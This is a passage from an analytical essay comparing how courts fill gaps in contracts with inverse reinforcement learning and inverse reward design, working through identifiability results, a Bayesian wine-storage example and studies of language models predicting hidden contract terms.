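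The following numbers fit the example. The first reward function gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. The second gives 2 for a diagonal step to the right and −1 for a straight one. For steps to the left, the signs are reversed. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under the first function and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3, which is also 1, under the second. Both give −1 on average for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. Each action therefore has the same average reward under both functions, so no behaviour on the slippery grid could distinguish them.

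If the grid stops being slippery, an attempt to go right always produces a straight step. The first reward function still gives 1 for this, but the second now gives −1, so an agent should go right under the first and left under the second. A program that had only watched an agent on the slippery grid, even forever, would have no basis for choosing between the two directions.

Skalse and Abate proved that the problem is general. If the transition probabilities change, even slightly and in a single state, some of the rewards that perfectly explain any given behaviour will be as far apart in the new environment as a reward and its exact opposite, which is the greatest distance the measure allows. The same holds if the discount factor changes, as long as people's actions affect what happens next. These results cover all three standard models of behaviour in IRL.

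These worst-case results establish that badly wrong rewards are always among the candidates, but not that a program will usually pick one. Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on where an action happens to lead, as the grid example requires, and put no limit on the size of the rewards. Under other assumptions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), guarantee that a reward learned from one expert (the usual word for the person observed) transfers to small changes in the transition probabilities.

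Power cuts are hard for a different reason. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that no number of experts can identify the reward when the environment contains a variable that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. If the collector hates rain, rain lowers the reward of every policy equally, so the hatred never affects what the collector does.

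This ignorance does no harm as long as nobody can control the weather. In a warehouse without a generator, nobody can control whether the room has power during an outage either. With a generator, somebody decides whether the room keeps its power. How much the collector minds an outage now matters for that decision, and the years without a generator contain no direct evidence of it.

There may still be indirect evidence. The collector once turned down a cellar for being too warm, and an outage also makes a cellar warm. If the program assumes that outages matter only through the temperature of the wine, it can work out from the earlier choice how much the collector wants to avoid them. Rolland and colleagues generalise this step by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, such as temperature and price. They show that the weights are easier to identify when there are fewer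 features. The inference then depends on the assumption that the features are the right ones, because the record alone is not enough to support it. A judge who treats a power cut as just another way for the room to get warm makes a similar assumption.

### What other environments can add

If a person's behaviour in one environment leaves their reward ambiguous, observing them in another can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Like most later work on the question, the paper assumes that people seek reward but also vary their choices to some degree.

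Rolland and colleagues found the exact condition under which two experts' behaviour identifies the reward they share. One expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, the value of being there, and any set of values is consistent with some reward. With N states, a second expert in a different environment brings the total to 2N unknowns, but the two descriptions of the reward must agree for every state and action, which gives a set of equations. The reward is identifiable, apart from a constant that never matters, exactly when these equations have rank 2N − 1, meaning that they fix everything except that constant. Two environments that differ only superficially do not meet this condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the two environments differ enough, the learned reward transfers to any transition probabilities.

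A useful second environment for the wine collector might be a city where the grid fails every week and some warehouses advertise generators. The price the collector paid for storage there would be better evidence of how much they value protection from outages than another twenty renewals at home.

The newest work is about choosing environments for the demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the program pick the setting for each new demonstration based on what is still uncertain. In one test, an expert moved through mazes with three possible goals of different worth, and the program could choose among 100 mazes. A version that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could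 reach no goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

The same study suggests that learning from a single setting can undo the expected advantage of IRL over copying, which is that goals carry over to new situations. Villin and colleagues trained several methods on a varied set of small random environments and tested them on 1,000 new ones. On their scale of worst-case loss, where lower is better, the program that chose its own environments scored 12.6. IRL in one fixed environment scored 24.4, worse than the 20.0 of a method that merely copied the expert's actions.

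Even careful choice of environments leaves some uncertainty about the reward. Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that cannot be learned from any of the available environments, so more demonstrations in those environments never reduce it. Their experiments had at most 49 states and used rewards that depend only on the state and action.

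When a program can't observe behaviour in another environment, it can plan for the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of equally plausible rewards the feasible set and propose choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward in it. Ramachandran and Amir's averaging can lead to a different choice from the same evidence. If the wine lover and the dealer are equally likely, averaging might favour cheap insurance, while guarding against the worst case might favour the generator. The record of behaviour doesn't determine which approach to take.

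All the repairs that use several experts also assume that the experts share one reward function, so they are in effect one person observed in several settings. A court that looked at other collectors' contracts would have to defend that assumption.

### Rational, perverse or merely habitual

Watching people in more places helps only if the program has a correct model of how they turn their aims into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) does not assume such a model. It describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and lapse. The program has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

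Three descriptions fit the collector's renewals equally well. The collector may want sound wine and choose sensibly, may want the wine ruined but always choose the action that serves this aim worst, or may want nothing and renew from fixed habit. The second description reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, which leaves every action the same, so no record of actions can distinguish the two. Observing the collector in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because perversity and habit can extend to whatever the collector does there.

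Any reward function fits any behaviour if the program may choose the planner freely. Whatever policy a machine follows to serve the person, it therefore cannot rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

A preference for simple explanations would not necessarily exclude the perverse collector, however silly that hypothesis seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By that measure, the perverse collector is about as simple as the sensible one, because two minus signs are enough to turn one into the other. The collector with a fixed habit is simpler than any realistic account, which would have to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods,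 and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument about minus signs is close to a proof if the programming language is reasonable. The claim that realistic accounts are more complex has weaker support. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and argue for it using examples and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

People do judge each other's aims, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone. A judge who assumes that a business doesn't want to lose money is using one. The Supreme Court's "notional reasonable people" in *Marks and Spencer* would hold many such assumptions.

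### Nearly right models

Practical IRL programs avoid this problem by fixing a model of behaviour in advance. But the earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) acknowledges that the standard models are wrong in most applications. For example, people often discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and many dislike risk. How wrong can a model be before the inferred reward is wrong too?

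Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much error a program can tolerate in each of the three standard models of how people choose. If the program assumes perfect choices, that assumption must be exactly right. If it uses Ramachandran and Amir's noisy rule, it can still find the best policies as long as the person has some chance of taking any action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of mistakes. To recover the ranking of all policies, it can be wrong only about the rule's parameter β. The third model, in which people trade off reward against keeping their choices varied, has a similar parameter, and the program can again be wrong only about that parameter if it is to recover the full ranking.

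None of the three guarantees an accurate reward if the program's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong. Errors in the transition probabilities are easy to make with contracts. Suppose the collector signed a contract with no term on generators. If the collector thought the grid never failed, the omission is no evidence of how much the wine matters. If the collector knew it failed every summer, the same omission suggests that the wine matters less, or that the fee was low enough to make up for the risk. To interpret the omission correctly, the program needs information about the collector's beliefs as well as actions. It also needs information about the alternatives, since renewing is weak evidence of a preference if the warm cellar was full.

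### IRL and language models

Much recent work applies IRL to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a Markov decision process without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The transition probabilities are therefore known exactly, which removes one of the errors that Skalse and Abate worry about. The missing reward function would measure how good the finished text is.

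The most common way to get a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers, and the model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers the first answer depends on the difference between the two scores, by the same formula as the collector's choice between two cellars, with β = 1. Sun and van der Schaar count this as IRL because it infers aims from human feedback. By contrast, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses the term IRL only for learning from demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar observe that different assumptions produce different reward models from the same data, and this holds under either definition.

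*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write reward functions as code, then improves them by evolutionary search until they match expert demonstrations. People can read the code and consider what it would do in a new setting before using it there. This can reveal a bad guess about the reward, although it doesn't make an ambiguous reward identifiable.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a simpler reward, which scores an answer on eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. A small statistical model learns how the demonstrations differ from the language model's own answers on these features, and an answer earns more reward the more it resembles a demonstration. Although the title refers to humans, another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment, with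 separate answers for adults and for children.

Wiliński and colleagues first trained a small model to copy 4,000 of these demonstrations. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 86%, so the reward captured something that copying had missed. Training on the inferred reward without the copying stage gave only 72%. These tests used new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, so they are closer to another year's renewal than to the first power cut. The researchers also chose the eight features themselves, so the reward gives no weight to a quality that none of the eight reflects, however much the demonstrators cared about it.

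## What is the best case that the two are one operation?

Legal economists described courts as estimators of hidden facts about the parties years before anyone compared contracts with reward functions. Their models contain most of the parts of an IRL program, so much of the case that gap-filling and preference learning are one operation consists of matching those parts. The match is even closer if the contract is compared with a reward function that somebody wrote down instead of a record of conduct.

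### Courts as estimators

*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman 2024) reports that almost all lawyers want contract interpretation to be a "prediction machine" that looks back to the signing and works out what the parties meant. Among the exceptions it acknowledges, the legal scholar Eyal Zamir argues that courts should read contracts in line with moral and social norms, and others would sometimes depart from the parties' intentions to encourage clearer drafting. Arbel's chapter *Time & Contract Interpretation* extends the description to what the parties would have said about a specific contingency, so it also covers gap-filling.

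The chapter also applies the bias-variance trade-off from machine learning to the old dispute over how much evidence a court should hear. An estimator that uses little evidence tends to give steady answers, but they may all be wrong in the same direction. One that uses a lot may be right on average but vary widely from case to case. Judges who stick to the written text and judges who admit the whole background both call their own method more accurate, and Arbel thinks they can because they mean different things by "accurate".

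Economists are more explicit about what the court is estimating. *Midstream Contract Interpretation* (Schwartz and Sepe 2024) gives an example in which a seller thinks the contract lets her deliver widget X whatever happens, while the buyer thinks it requires the cheaper widget Y when demand is low. Demand turns out to be low, and the court settles the dispute by combining "signals" to identify the parties' type. These signals are the written contract, what the seller was prepared to deliver, what happened, and perhaps the commercial setting. On this account, New York courts, which rely mainly on the writing, and California courts, which admit much more evidence, disagree about which signals to use.

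The word "type" has two meanings in this literature, and only one of them supports the identity claim. In *Conceptualizing Contractual Interpretation*, Schwartz and Watson (2013) use it to mean the performance the parties intended to trade. In IRL terms, that is closer to a policy than to a reward function, because it specifies what to do but not why. If the parties never thought about power cuts, they had no intention about them for a court to find.

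Shavell, in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, uses a type that can reach such cases. In his model, x(θ, a, t) is what an act a is worth to both parties together in contingency θ if they are of type t. A contract is a list of events with an act for each, and it has a gap if some contingency is not on the list. The court sees the contract and the contingency but not the type, although it knows how common each type is. Shavell then asks what rule for completing contracts would serve the whole population best. He proves that, if both parties to each contract have the same information, the best rule fills a gap with the act that maximises

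$$\int x(\theta,a,t)\,dF(t\mid K)$$

where F(t | K) is the distribution of types among parties who write the contract K. In words, the court picks the act with the highest average payoff among the kinds of people who would have signed this document.

This is very close to what Ramachandran and Amir's program does when it plans for the average of the rewards that might explain someone's behaviour. The main difference is that in Shavell's model each type of party writes the contract that is best for it, whereas the program allows for people making mistakes.

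In one of Shavell's examples, someone renovating a kitchen contracts for an oak floor, with no exceptions. In perhaps 3% of circumstances they would not want oak, for instance if a shortage delayed delivery by six months. A court might infer from the word "oak" that they would then prefer another hardwood, such as maple, to tile. The court would be inferring the taste that explains the order, then using it to find a different floor that satisfies the same taste. Here the court overrides a broad term instead of filling a gap, but Shavell's formula covers both.

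His result describes what the best court would do, which may not be what real courts do, and he warns lawyers not to read a stylised model as a call for judicial activism. Lawyers have also seldom put the idea in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a prior on new evidence. *Strained Interpretations*, by an Oxford legal scholar, recommends the theorem and mentions only one earlier exception, Listokin's *Bayesian Contractual Interpretation* (2010).

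### Matching the parts

If a court works as Shavell's model recommends, each part of its reasoning has a counterpart in Bayesian IRL.

| Part | Court | IRL program |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The written terms, the parties' dealings and the trade setting | A record of states and actions |
| Prior | How common each type is among people who make such contracts | The probability of each reward function before any observation |
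| Likelihood | How likely each type was to agree to these terms | How likely each reward function makes the recorded actions |
| New contingency | The event on which the contract is silent | A state or environment outside the record |
| Output | An estimate of the joint payoff, which points to a term | An estimate of the reward, which points to a policy |

One objection to the identity claim is that English judges ask about reasonable people and not about the real parties. A defender can reply, using the row for the prior, that the reasonable person is simply a strong prior. Most collectors and warehouses resemble reasonable ones, and a court seldom has enough evidence of their quirks to conclude otherwise. This reply explains much of what judges do, but enough evidence overrides any ordinary prior, while the English test lets a judge keep to the reasonable person however strong the evidence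 about the real parties is.

The likelihood is harder to match. Standard IRL assumes that people act for the rewards their actions bring. When the collector renews in the cooled cellar, for example, the reward is cool wine. But a clause matters only because of what it will later make somebody else do, so a program that learns from clauses needs a different account of how preferences produce the evidence.

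### A reward function that leaves out lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives such an account for reward functions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that rewards reaching the target and gives more reward for dirt than for grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally has no reason to avoid the lava and may drive into it.

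The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, instead of as the definition of it. The paper calls what she wrote the proxy reward and what she wants the true reward. It makes one central assumption, which is that Alice is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces, by her own true standards, in the environment she had in mind. As a formula:

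$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\middle|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here M̃ is the environment Alice had in mind, w̃ is the proxy she wrote, a list of weights on features such as grass, and w* is the list of her true weights. π gives the probability that a robot following the proxy in M̃ takes route ξ, and φ(ξ) records the features of that route. The expectation is therefore how highly Alice would rate the robot's behaviour on average. β measures how reliable she is as a designer, just as it measured reliability in the formula for the collector's choices.

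The robot infers w* by multiplying this likelihood by a prior. For each candidate w*, it must also divide by a sum over every proxy Alice could have written, because a proxy is good evidence of a preference only if the alternatives would have served that preference worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that not all are, since the speaker could easily have said "all".

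Suppose Alice could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it across the grass, and she wrote the first. With β = 2, she had an 88% chance of writing it if she truly prefers dirt by 1 unit, but only a 12% chance if she truly prefers grass by 1 unit. Her choice therefore gives the robot strong evidence that she prefers dirt.

The environment Alice had in mind contains no lava, so each proxy reward is worth the same to an Alice who hates lava as to an Alice who doesn't mind it. Both were equally likely to write the one the robot received, so it doesn't change the prior odds between them. A robot that reasons this way can discover that the written reward contains no information about lava, which in contract terms is a gap.

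### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The designer had in mind a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot then had to travel across maps that were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava square. In the easier tests, the robot had a separate feature that identified lava. In the harder ones, it had only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer had never given it an example of lava.

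The robot that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often than the one that took it literally, even when nothing identified lava for it. The task was much harder for both in a version where the program first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, then applied the reward to those labels. It labeled some lava squares "target", so the robot could no longer detect that those squares were new.

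In another test, two sensors identified the same squares as targets on the original map, but on the new maps some squares registered as targets on one sensor and as grass on the other. The written reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked just as well on the original map, so the reasoning robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

These are simulations with artificial designers. In the easier tests, the computer picked the written reward at random. The paper left studies of human designers for later. Its model treats designers' errors as random, although people who write instructions may well make the same mistake repeatedly.

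### Why a contract is more like a written reward

A contract resembles Alice's reward function more than it resembles the collector's renewals, because its drafters wrote it in advance to guide behaviour and had only certain situations in mind.

Shavell's model helps explain which situations those are. If writing a term costs something and proving in court what the parties would have wanted costs much more, a specific term is worth writing only for a contingency whose probability exceeds the first cost divided by the second. If a term costs 1 to write and the evidence would cost 50 to present, the parties won't write a specific term for anything with a probability of 2% or less. So one would expect contracts to have gaps for rare events, as with Alice and the lava.

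The likeness extends to reading a document as a whole. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) considers a designer who writes a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot treats each function as an observation of the same true reward and combines them into one that should work more widely. A judge does something similar when reading the storage fee, the temperature clause and the right to fetch bottles together and asking what kind of deal would contain all three.

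The legal economists Schwartz and Watson also distinguish between inferring intent from the performance a party offered and inferring it from a document. They find that arbitration appeals more to parties in the first case. Inferring intent from the offered performance corresponds to IRL, and inferring it from a document corresponds to inverse reward design.

A defender of the identity claim loses little by switching between inverse reward design and IRL, because the second can be used to approximate the first. Inverse reward design requires a sum over all the rewards that Alice might have written, which is very hard to compute, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut. The robot works out how it would behave in the original environment if it obeyed the written reward. It then runs IRL as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times, with a higher β the better a designer it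 thinks she is. A court could similarly picture the parties carrying out a contract as written in an ordinary year, and give that picture more weight if experienced lawyers had drafted the contract than if the parties had scribbled it on a napkin.

The *Johnson & Johnson* litigation fits this framework well. When the parties signed, a 510(k) notification and permission to sell the robot went together, like the two sensors in Lavaland, so a milestone that named the notification would have served parties who really cared about permission. Then the FDA closed the 510(k) route, and the two no longer went together. Vice Chancellor Will found that the parties had written for a world in which the route stayed open. If so, the words "510(k)" show very little about which of the two they cared about. Justice LeGrow held that they had foreseen that the FDA might interfere, which would make their choice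 of words informative.

The formula therefore produces either judgment, depending on the environment entered for M̃. This is good evidence that the formula captures how the judges reasoned. But a robot that uses inverse reward design is given M̃ at the start. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what else it is given, including the other rewards that the designer could have written and how a robot would act on each. In Delaware, the main dispute was over what the parties had in mind, and the foreseeability rule in effect replaces M̃ with what experienced companies could have had in mind.

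### The wine case in numbers

Suppose backup power would cost the warehouse 60 over the life of the storage contract. It is worth 100 to a cautious collector and 30 to a thrifty one. A duty to provide it would create a joint surplus of 40 if the collector is cautious and a joint loss of 30 if thrifty. The judge doesn't know which type this collector is, but knows that about 40% of collectors who rent such rooms are cautious.

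On that information alone, the judge should not imply the duty. Its expected surplus is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 30, or −2.

Now suppose the contract has a clause that requires the warehouse to log the temperature of the room every hour. It doesn't mention power cuts. Cautious collectors ask for such a clause 80% of the time, and thrifty ones 20% of the time. The probability that this collector is cautious becomes

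$$P(\text{cautious}\mid\text{clause})=\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2}=\frac{0.32}{0.44}\approx0.73$$

and the expected surplus of the duty is about 0.73 × 40 − 0.27 × 30, or +21. A clause about record-keeping has changed the best answer to a question about generators.

The absence of such a clause would also be evidence, lowering the probability of a cautious collector to 14% and the expected surplus of the duty to −20. A judge who then refused to imply the duty would be relying on what the parties left out, as LeGrow did.

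An IRL program with the same numbers would reach the same figures, because there is only one calculation to do. This is probably the most persuasive form of the argument that gap-filling and preference learning are the same. The result depends heavily on the inputs, though. If only 10% of collectors were cautious, the logging clause would raise the probability to 31%, and the duty would still lose about 8 on average.

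The inference also assumes that a single trait, caution, explains both the wish for a temperature log and the wish for a generator. A dealer might want the log to show to buyers, and be as happy with insurance as with a generator. Adding the dealer as a third type would make the clause weaker evidence of a wish for a generator.

### Defaults from other people's choices

A real judge would need a source for the 40%, 80% and 20%. Porat and Strahilevitz propose a possible one in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014). They want default rules to vary with people's characteristics and past behaviour, whereas the law now mostly gives everyone the same defaults.

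Their first example is inheritance. According to research they cite, 55% of married fathers leave all their property to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. A single rule for everyone who dies without a will must therefore disappoint more people than necessary. The simple solution is to set different defaults for men and women. The more ambitious one is to examine how the dead person shopped and lived, find people with similar habits who made wills, and use those wills as a template.

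Porat and Strahilevitz apply the idea to contracts with two home buyers, Steven and Sarah. Steven moves often and has no attachment to property. Sarah spends months looking for the perfect place and believes strongly that people should keep their promises. The same seller breaks his contract with each of them. Courts would now typically give both buyers the same remedy. Porat and Strahilevitz would give Steven money and order the seller to transfer the house to Sarah, provided that the seller and the court could verify what the two buyers were like.

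They would get the data from a small group of volunteers they call "guinea pigs", who receive a great deal of information about possible terms and plenty of time to choose. Their choices then become the defaults for people with similar personalities, backgrounds and observed behaviour. For the wine case, one could explain power cuts thoroughly to a few hundred collectors, ask what they would pay for a generator to find what share of them are cautious, and then count how many in each group have logging clauses.

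This proposal is among the closest in legal scholarship to machine learning, but it resembles copying more than IRL. A program can assign Sarah the choice made by the volunteers most like her without modeling what she wants or why they chose as they did. If nobody asked the volunteers about the event that later happened, the program has no choice to copy, whereas an estimate of the reasons behind their choices might still give an answer. The proposal therefore supports version (c) of the identity claim, that gap-filling is value learning in a broad sense, better than it supports the claim that gap-filling is IRL.

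Porat and Strahilevitz are also proposing a reform, since they say that the law usually tailors default rules to kinds of transaction and not to the personal characteristics of the parties. Objections to their proposal include stereotyping, loss of privacy and the risk that people will change their behaviour to get a better default. They concede that some of the objections have force.

### From preferences to a term

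The argument so far has treated two steps as one. In the inverse step, the court or program infers preferences from evidence, which in the wine case produces the figure of 73%. In the forward step, the court or program works out which term or action those preferences support. Strictly speaking, IRL is only the inverse step. The forward step is ordinary planning, for which machine learning has other methods, so a court that fills a gap should be compared to an IRL program with a planner attached.

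The forward step involves choices that the evidence doesn't settle. The first is which terms to consider. Suppose the warehouse could have a duty to warn collectors that it has no generator, instead of a duty to own one. The warning costs 5. It is worth 30 to a cautious collector, who can make other arrangements, and 10 to a thrifty one, so the joint surplus is 25 or 5. Without the logging clause, the warning is the better term, with an expected surplus of 13 against −2 for the generator. With the clause, the generator is slightly better, at about 21 against 20. A judge who never thought of the warning would therefore miss the best term when there is no logging clause, however accurately the judge estimated the collector's type.

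The planner also needs a rule for uncertainty. Stein (2022), in *Probabilism in Legal Interpretation*, argues that judges should give a statute or constitution the meaning that its drafters most probably intended. A judge who treated contracts this way would find the most probable type and choose the best term for it. Averaging over the types can favor a different term. If a cautious collector valued protection at 300, the generator would be worth more on average than no term, even if the collector had only a one in five chance of being cautious. Schwartz and Watson think that courts aim for accuracy where they should aim for welfare, and that this leads to too many trials.

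Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a third rule, which is to plan for the worst plausible reward. With inverse reward design, the robot can infer only that the written reward doesn't cover lava, not that lava is bad. If it planned for the average of the possible rewards, it would ignore how uncertain that average was. Planning for the worst plausible reward makes it avoid lava, but would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

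They add that planning for the worst case requires a baseline, since rewards are relative. For a court, the natural baseline is the contract as it stands. A cautious judge would then imply a term only if every plausible type of party would be better off with it. The generator fails this test because it loses 30 if the collector is thrifty, while the warning passes because both types gain.

This looks much like English law, where a term implied under the officious bystander test also needs the agreement of both parties, and where the judges in *The Moorcock* implied only a duty to check and warn. Someone who thinks the two are one operation can therefore argue that the courts' threshold is a cautious way of planning under uncertainty about preferences.

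That argument works only while there is some uncertainty. Suppose the collector's letters prove beyond doubt that the collector is cautious. Leaving aside the price the parties would have set for the generator, every one of these planning rules now favours it, because it creates a surplus of 40 and the warning creates 25. An English judge would accept the letters but still ask whether the storage contract was incoherent without a generator.

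## How much of a missing term can be predicted from the rest of the contract?

The wine calculation worked because a clause about temperature logs was evidence of a wish for a generator, but the numbers behind that link were invented. Whether the written terms of real contracts are evidence of unwritten ones is an empirical question. Legal scholars have mostly assumed that they are weak evidence. Arbel and Hoffman set out to test the view that a contract stops being useful evidence soon after its words stop addressing the dispute, and that a judge who supplies a term beyond that point must be relying on policy, standard defaults or personal preference.

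Arbel and Hoffman took contracts that real parties had negotiated and signed, hid one term in each, and asked people and language models to predict what it provided. Developers train some language models in much the same way, by hiding part of a text and checking the model's guess against the original. This method lets researchers check each prediction against what the parties actually agreed to. In an ordinary dispute over a gap, nobody can check a judge's answer because nobody knows what the parties would have agreed to.

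### The extra bottles

The main experiment used three contracts from American court files. In one, a booking agency kept its commission on a rapper's cancelled concert unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In another, a client who settled an injury claim without telling his lawyers still owed them their full fee. The longest and most technical was a supply agreement between the packaging company CKS and Milo's Tea Company.

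Milo's had agreed to buy all its supplies of certain plastic containers from CKS. The contract listed bottle types, prices, estimated yearly volumes and minimum production runs. Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute to go with it. Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for several months, but Milo's then decides that it doesn't need them and refuses to take them. Readers saw the whole contract except for a clause on inventory. They had to decide whether CKS could make Milo's pay, and chose from four answers:

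- no, because the parties did not agree to use forecasts for planning inventory;
- no, because the parties allowed payment only on signed purchase orders;
- yes, because Milo's gave a projection and CKS relied on it;
- yes, because CKS has held the bottles for a long time.

The answer about the projection is correct because the hidden clause let CKS bill Milo's for stock CKS held "as a result of a purchase order or forecast". The clause also covered stock CKS had held for more than three months. Arbel and Hoffman admit that this makes the last answer tempting and that the clause's grammar is awkward, so some readers who chose a "wrong" answer may have understood the deal quite well.

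Most of the lawyers who missed the question chose the answer about signed purchase orders. *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman's informal summary of the study, reports that 37.5% of the lawyers got it right, against 61.6% of lay readers. The lawyers' comments showed that they had thought about the point and believed signed orders were the industry norm. They may well have been right about the industry, but these two companies had agreed to something else.

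### People, lawyers and models

Arbel and Hoffman tested 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, running each model 20 times. Random guessing would score 25%. Lay readers averaged 55% across the three contracts, law students did slightly better, and lawyers reached about 59%. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that legal training helps. The models averaged 88%, and individual models ranged from 70% to 100%.

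Accuracy varied widely between the contracts, which the averages don't show. Lay readers scored 71% on the lawyers' fee but only 32% on the concert, not much better than guessing. The leading models scored above 90% on both. On the bottles, however, the models were right in 84 of 120 runs, or 70%, not far above the lay readers.

A follow-up question tested whether readers who had picked the right answer also knew the details. For the bottles, it asked what price CKS could charge. The hidden clause let CKS choose between the current price and the cost of raw materials plus storage. In the 84 runs where the model had answered the first question correctly, it never got this one right. In 81 of them, it chose the original contract price, which appears prominently in the agreement's first section. People did much better on this question. Across all three contracts, however, the models answered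 both questions correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people and about 6% by chance.

This failure matters for gap-filling because a judge who decides that Milo's must pay still has to state how much. The models usually identified the winner of the bottle dispute without being able to work out the term.

### The deal or the type of deal?

A reader might predict a hidden term because this contract contains clues to it, or because most contracts of the same type include it. In the Bayesian terms used for the wine case, the clues provide the likelihood, and knowledge of similar contracts provides the prior. Arbel and Hoffman tried several ways to separate these two sources of prediction.

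In one test, the models were told that the contract was missing because of a user error, and had to guess from its title, the dispute and the possible answers. Their score fell only from 88% to 68%. It didn't fall at all in the fee and bottle cases, but it dropped almost to chance in the concert case, apparently because that agreement was unusual for its type.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one third from the language of the particular contract. The scores fit that estimate if we subtract the 25% that guessing would achieve. That leaves 43 points without the contract, about two thirds of the 63 points with it. The 43 points may overstate how much came from general expectations about deals, since the description of a dispute and the wording of the options can also reveal the answer.

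In another test, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side but kept the same questions and options. The score fell to 60%. In a summary, Hoffman says it fell because the models changed their predictions to ones that were now incorrect. If so, 60% of the answers stayed the same although the contract had changed direction. But the paper also uses 60% as its estimate of the models' accuracy on unusual deals, which would mean that they usually followed the reversed text. The paper's description of the models as "excessively obstinate" fits Hoffman's explanation better. Either way, changing the text changed some predictions, but it is unclear whether it changed most of them.

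Another test used 119 commercial contracts from filings with the US securities regulator, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The models again chose among four answers.

| Hidden terms | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 119 contracts | 87% |
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights | 67% |
| Indemnification | 61% |
| Terms that match the usual default | 93.6% |
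| Terms that depart from it | 59.8% |

Two of the models had finished training before the parties filed 112 of the contracts, and they did as well on those as on the whole set, so the models had not simply memorised the documents. But accuracy was much higher for standard documents than for terms that parties usually negotiate individually.

Given the last two rows, about 97 of the 119 hidden terms must have matched the usual default for the overall score to be 87%. Always picking the usual term without reading the contract would therefore have scored about 82%, assuming that term was always among the options. The models did only about six points better overall. They did slightly worse than this strategy on ordinary terms and far better on unusual ones, where it would score close to zero.

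The rest of the contract helped, mainly where the parties had agreed to something unusual. But since most hidden terms were ordinary, knowledge of typical deals could account for most of the correct answers. A language model sorted the terms into usual and unusual, and Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that experts might sort some differently.

They also point out that roughly 60% on unusual deals is still higher than the score of every group of humans they tested. The comparison isn't fair, because the humans were tested only on the three contracts in the main experiment, where they scored 55% and 59%. Nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual terms in the larger set of 119 contracts.

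Arbel and Hoffman also ran a test on 145 contracts that replaced the four options with a yes-or-no question about who should win. Models often guessed the winner from the dispute alone, so Arbel and Hoffman looked separately at the disputes that the other models had mostly gotten wrong without the contract. For these, seeing the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, a large gain but still no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. The contract seems to have corrected a misleading first impression without providing a reliable answer. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and when they tried to identify hard disputes in advance, they found no reliable gain.

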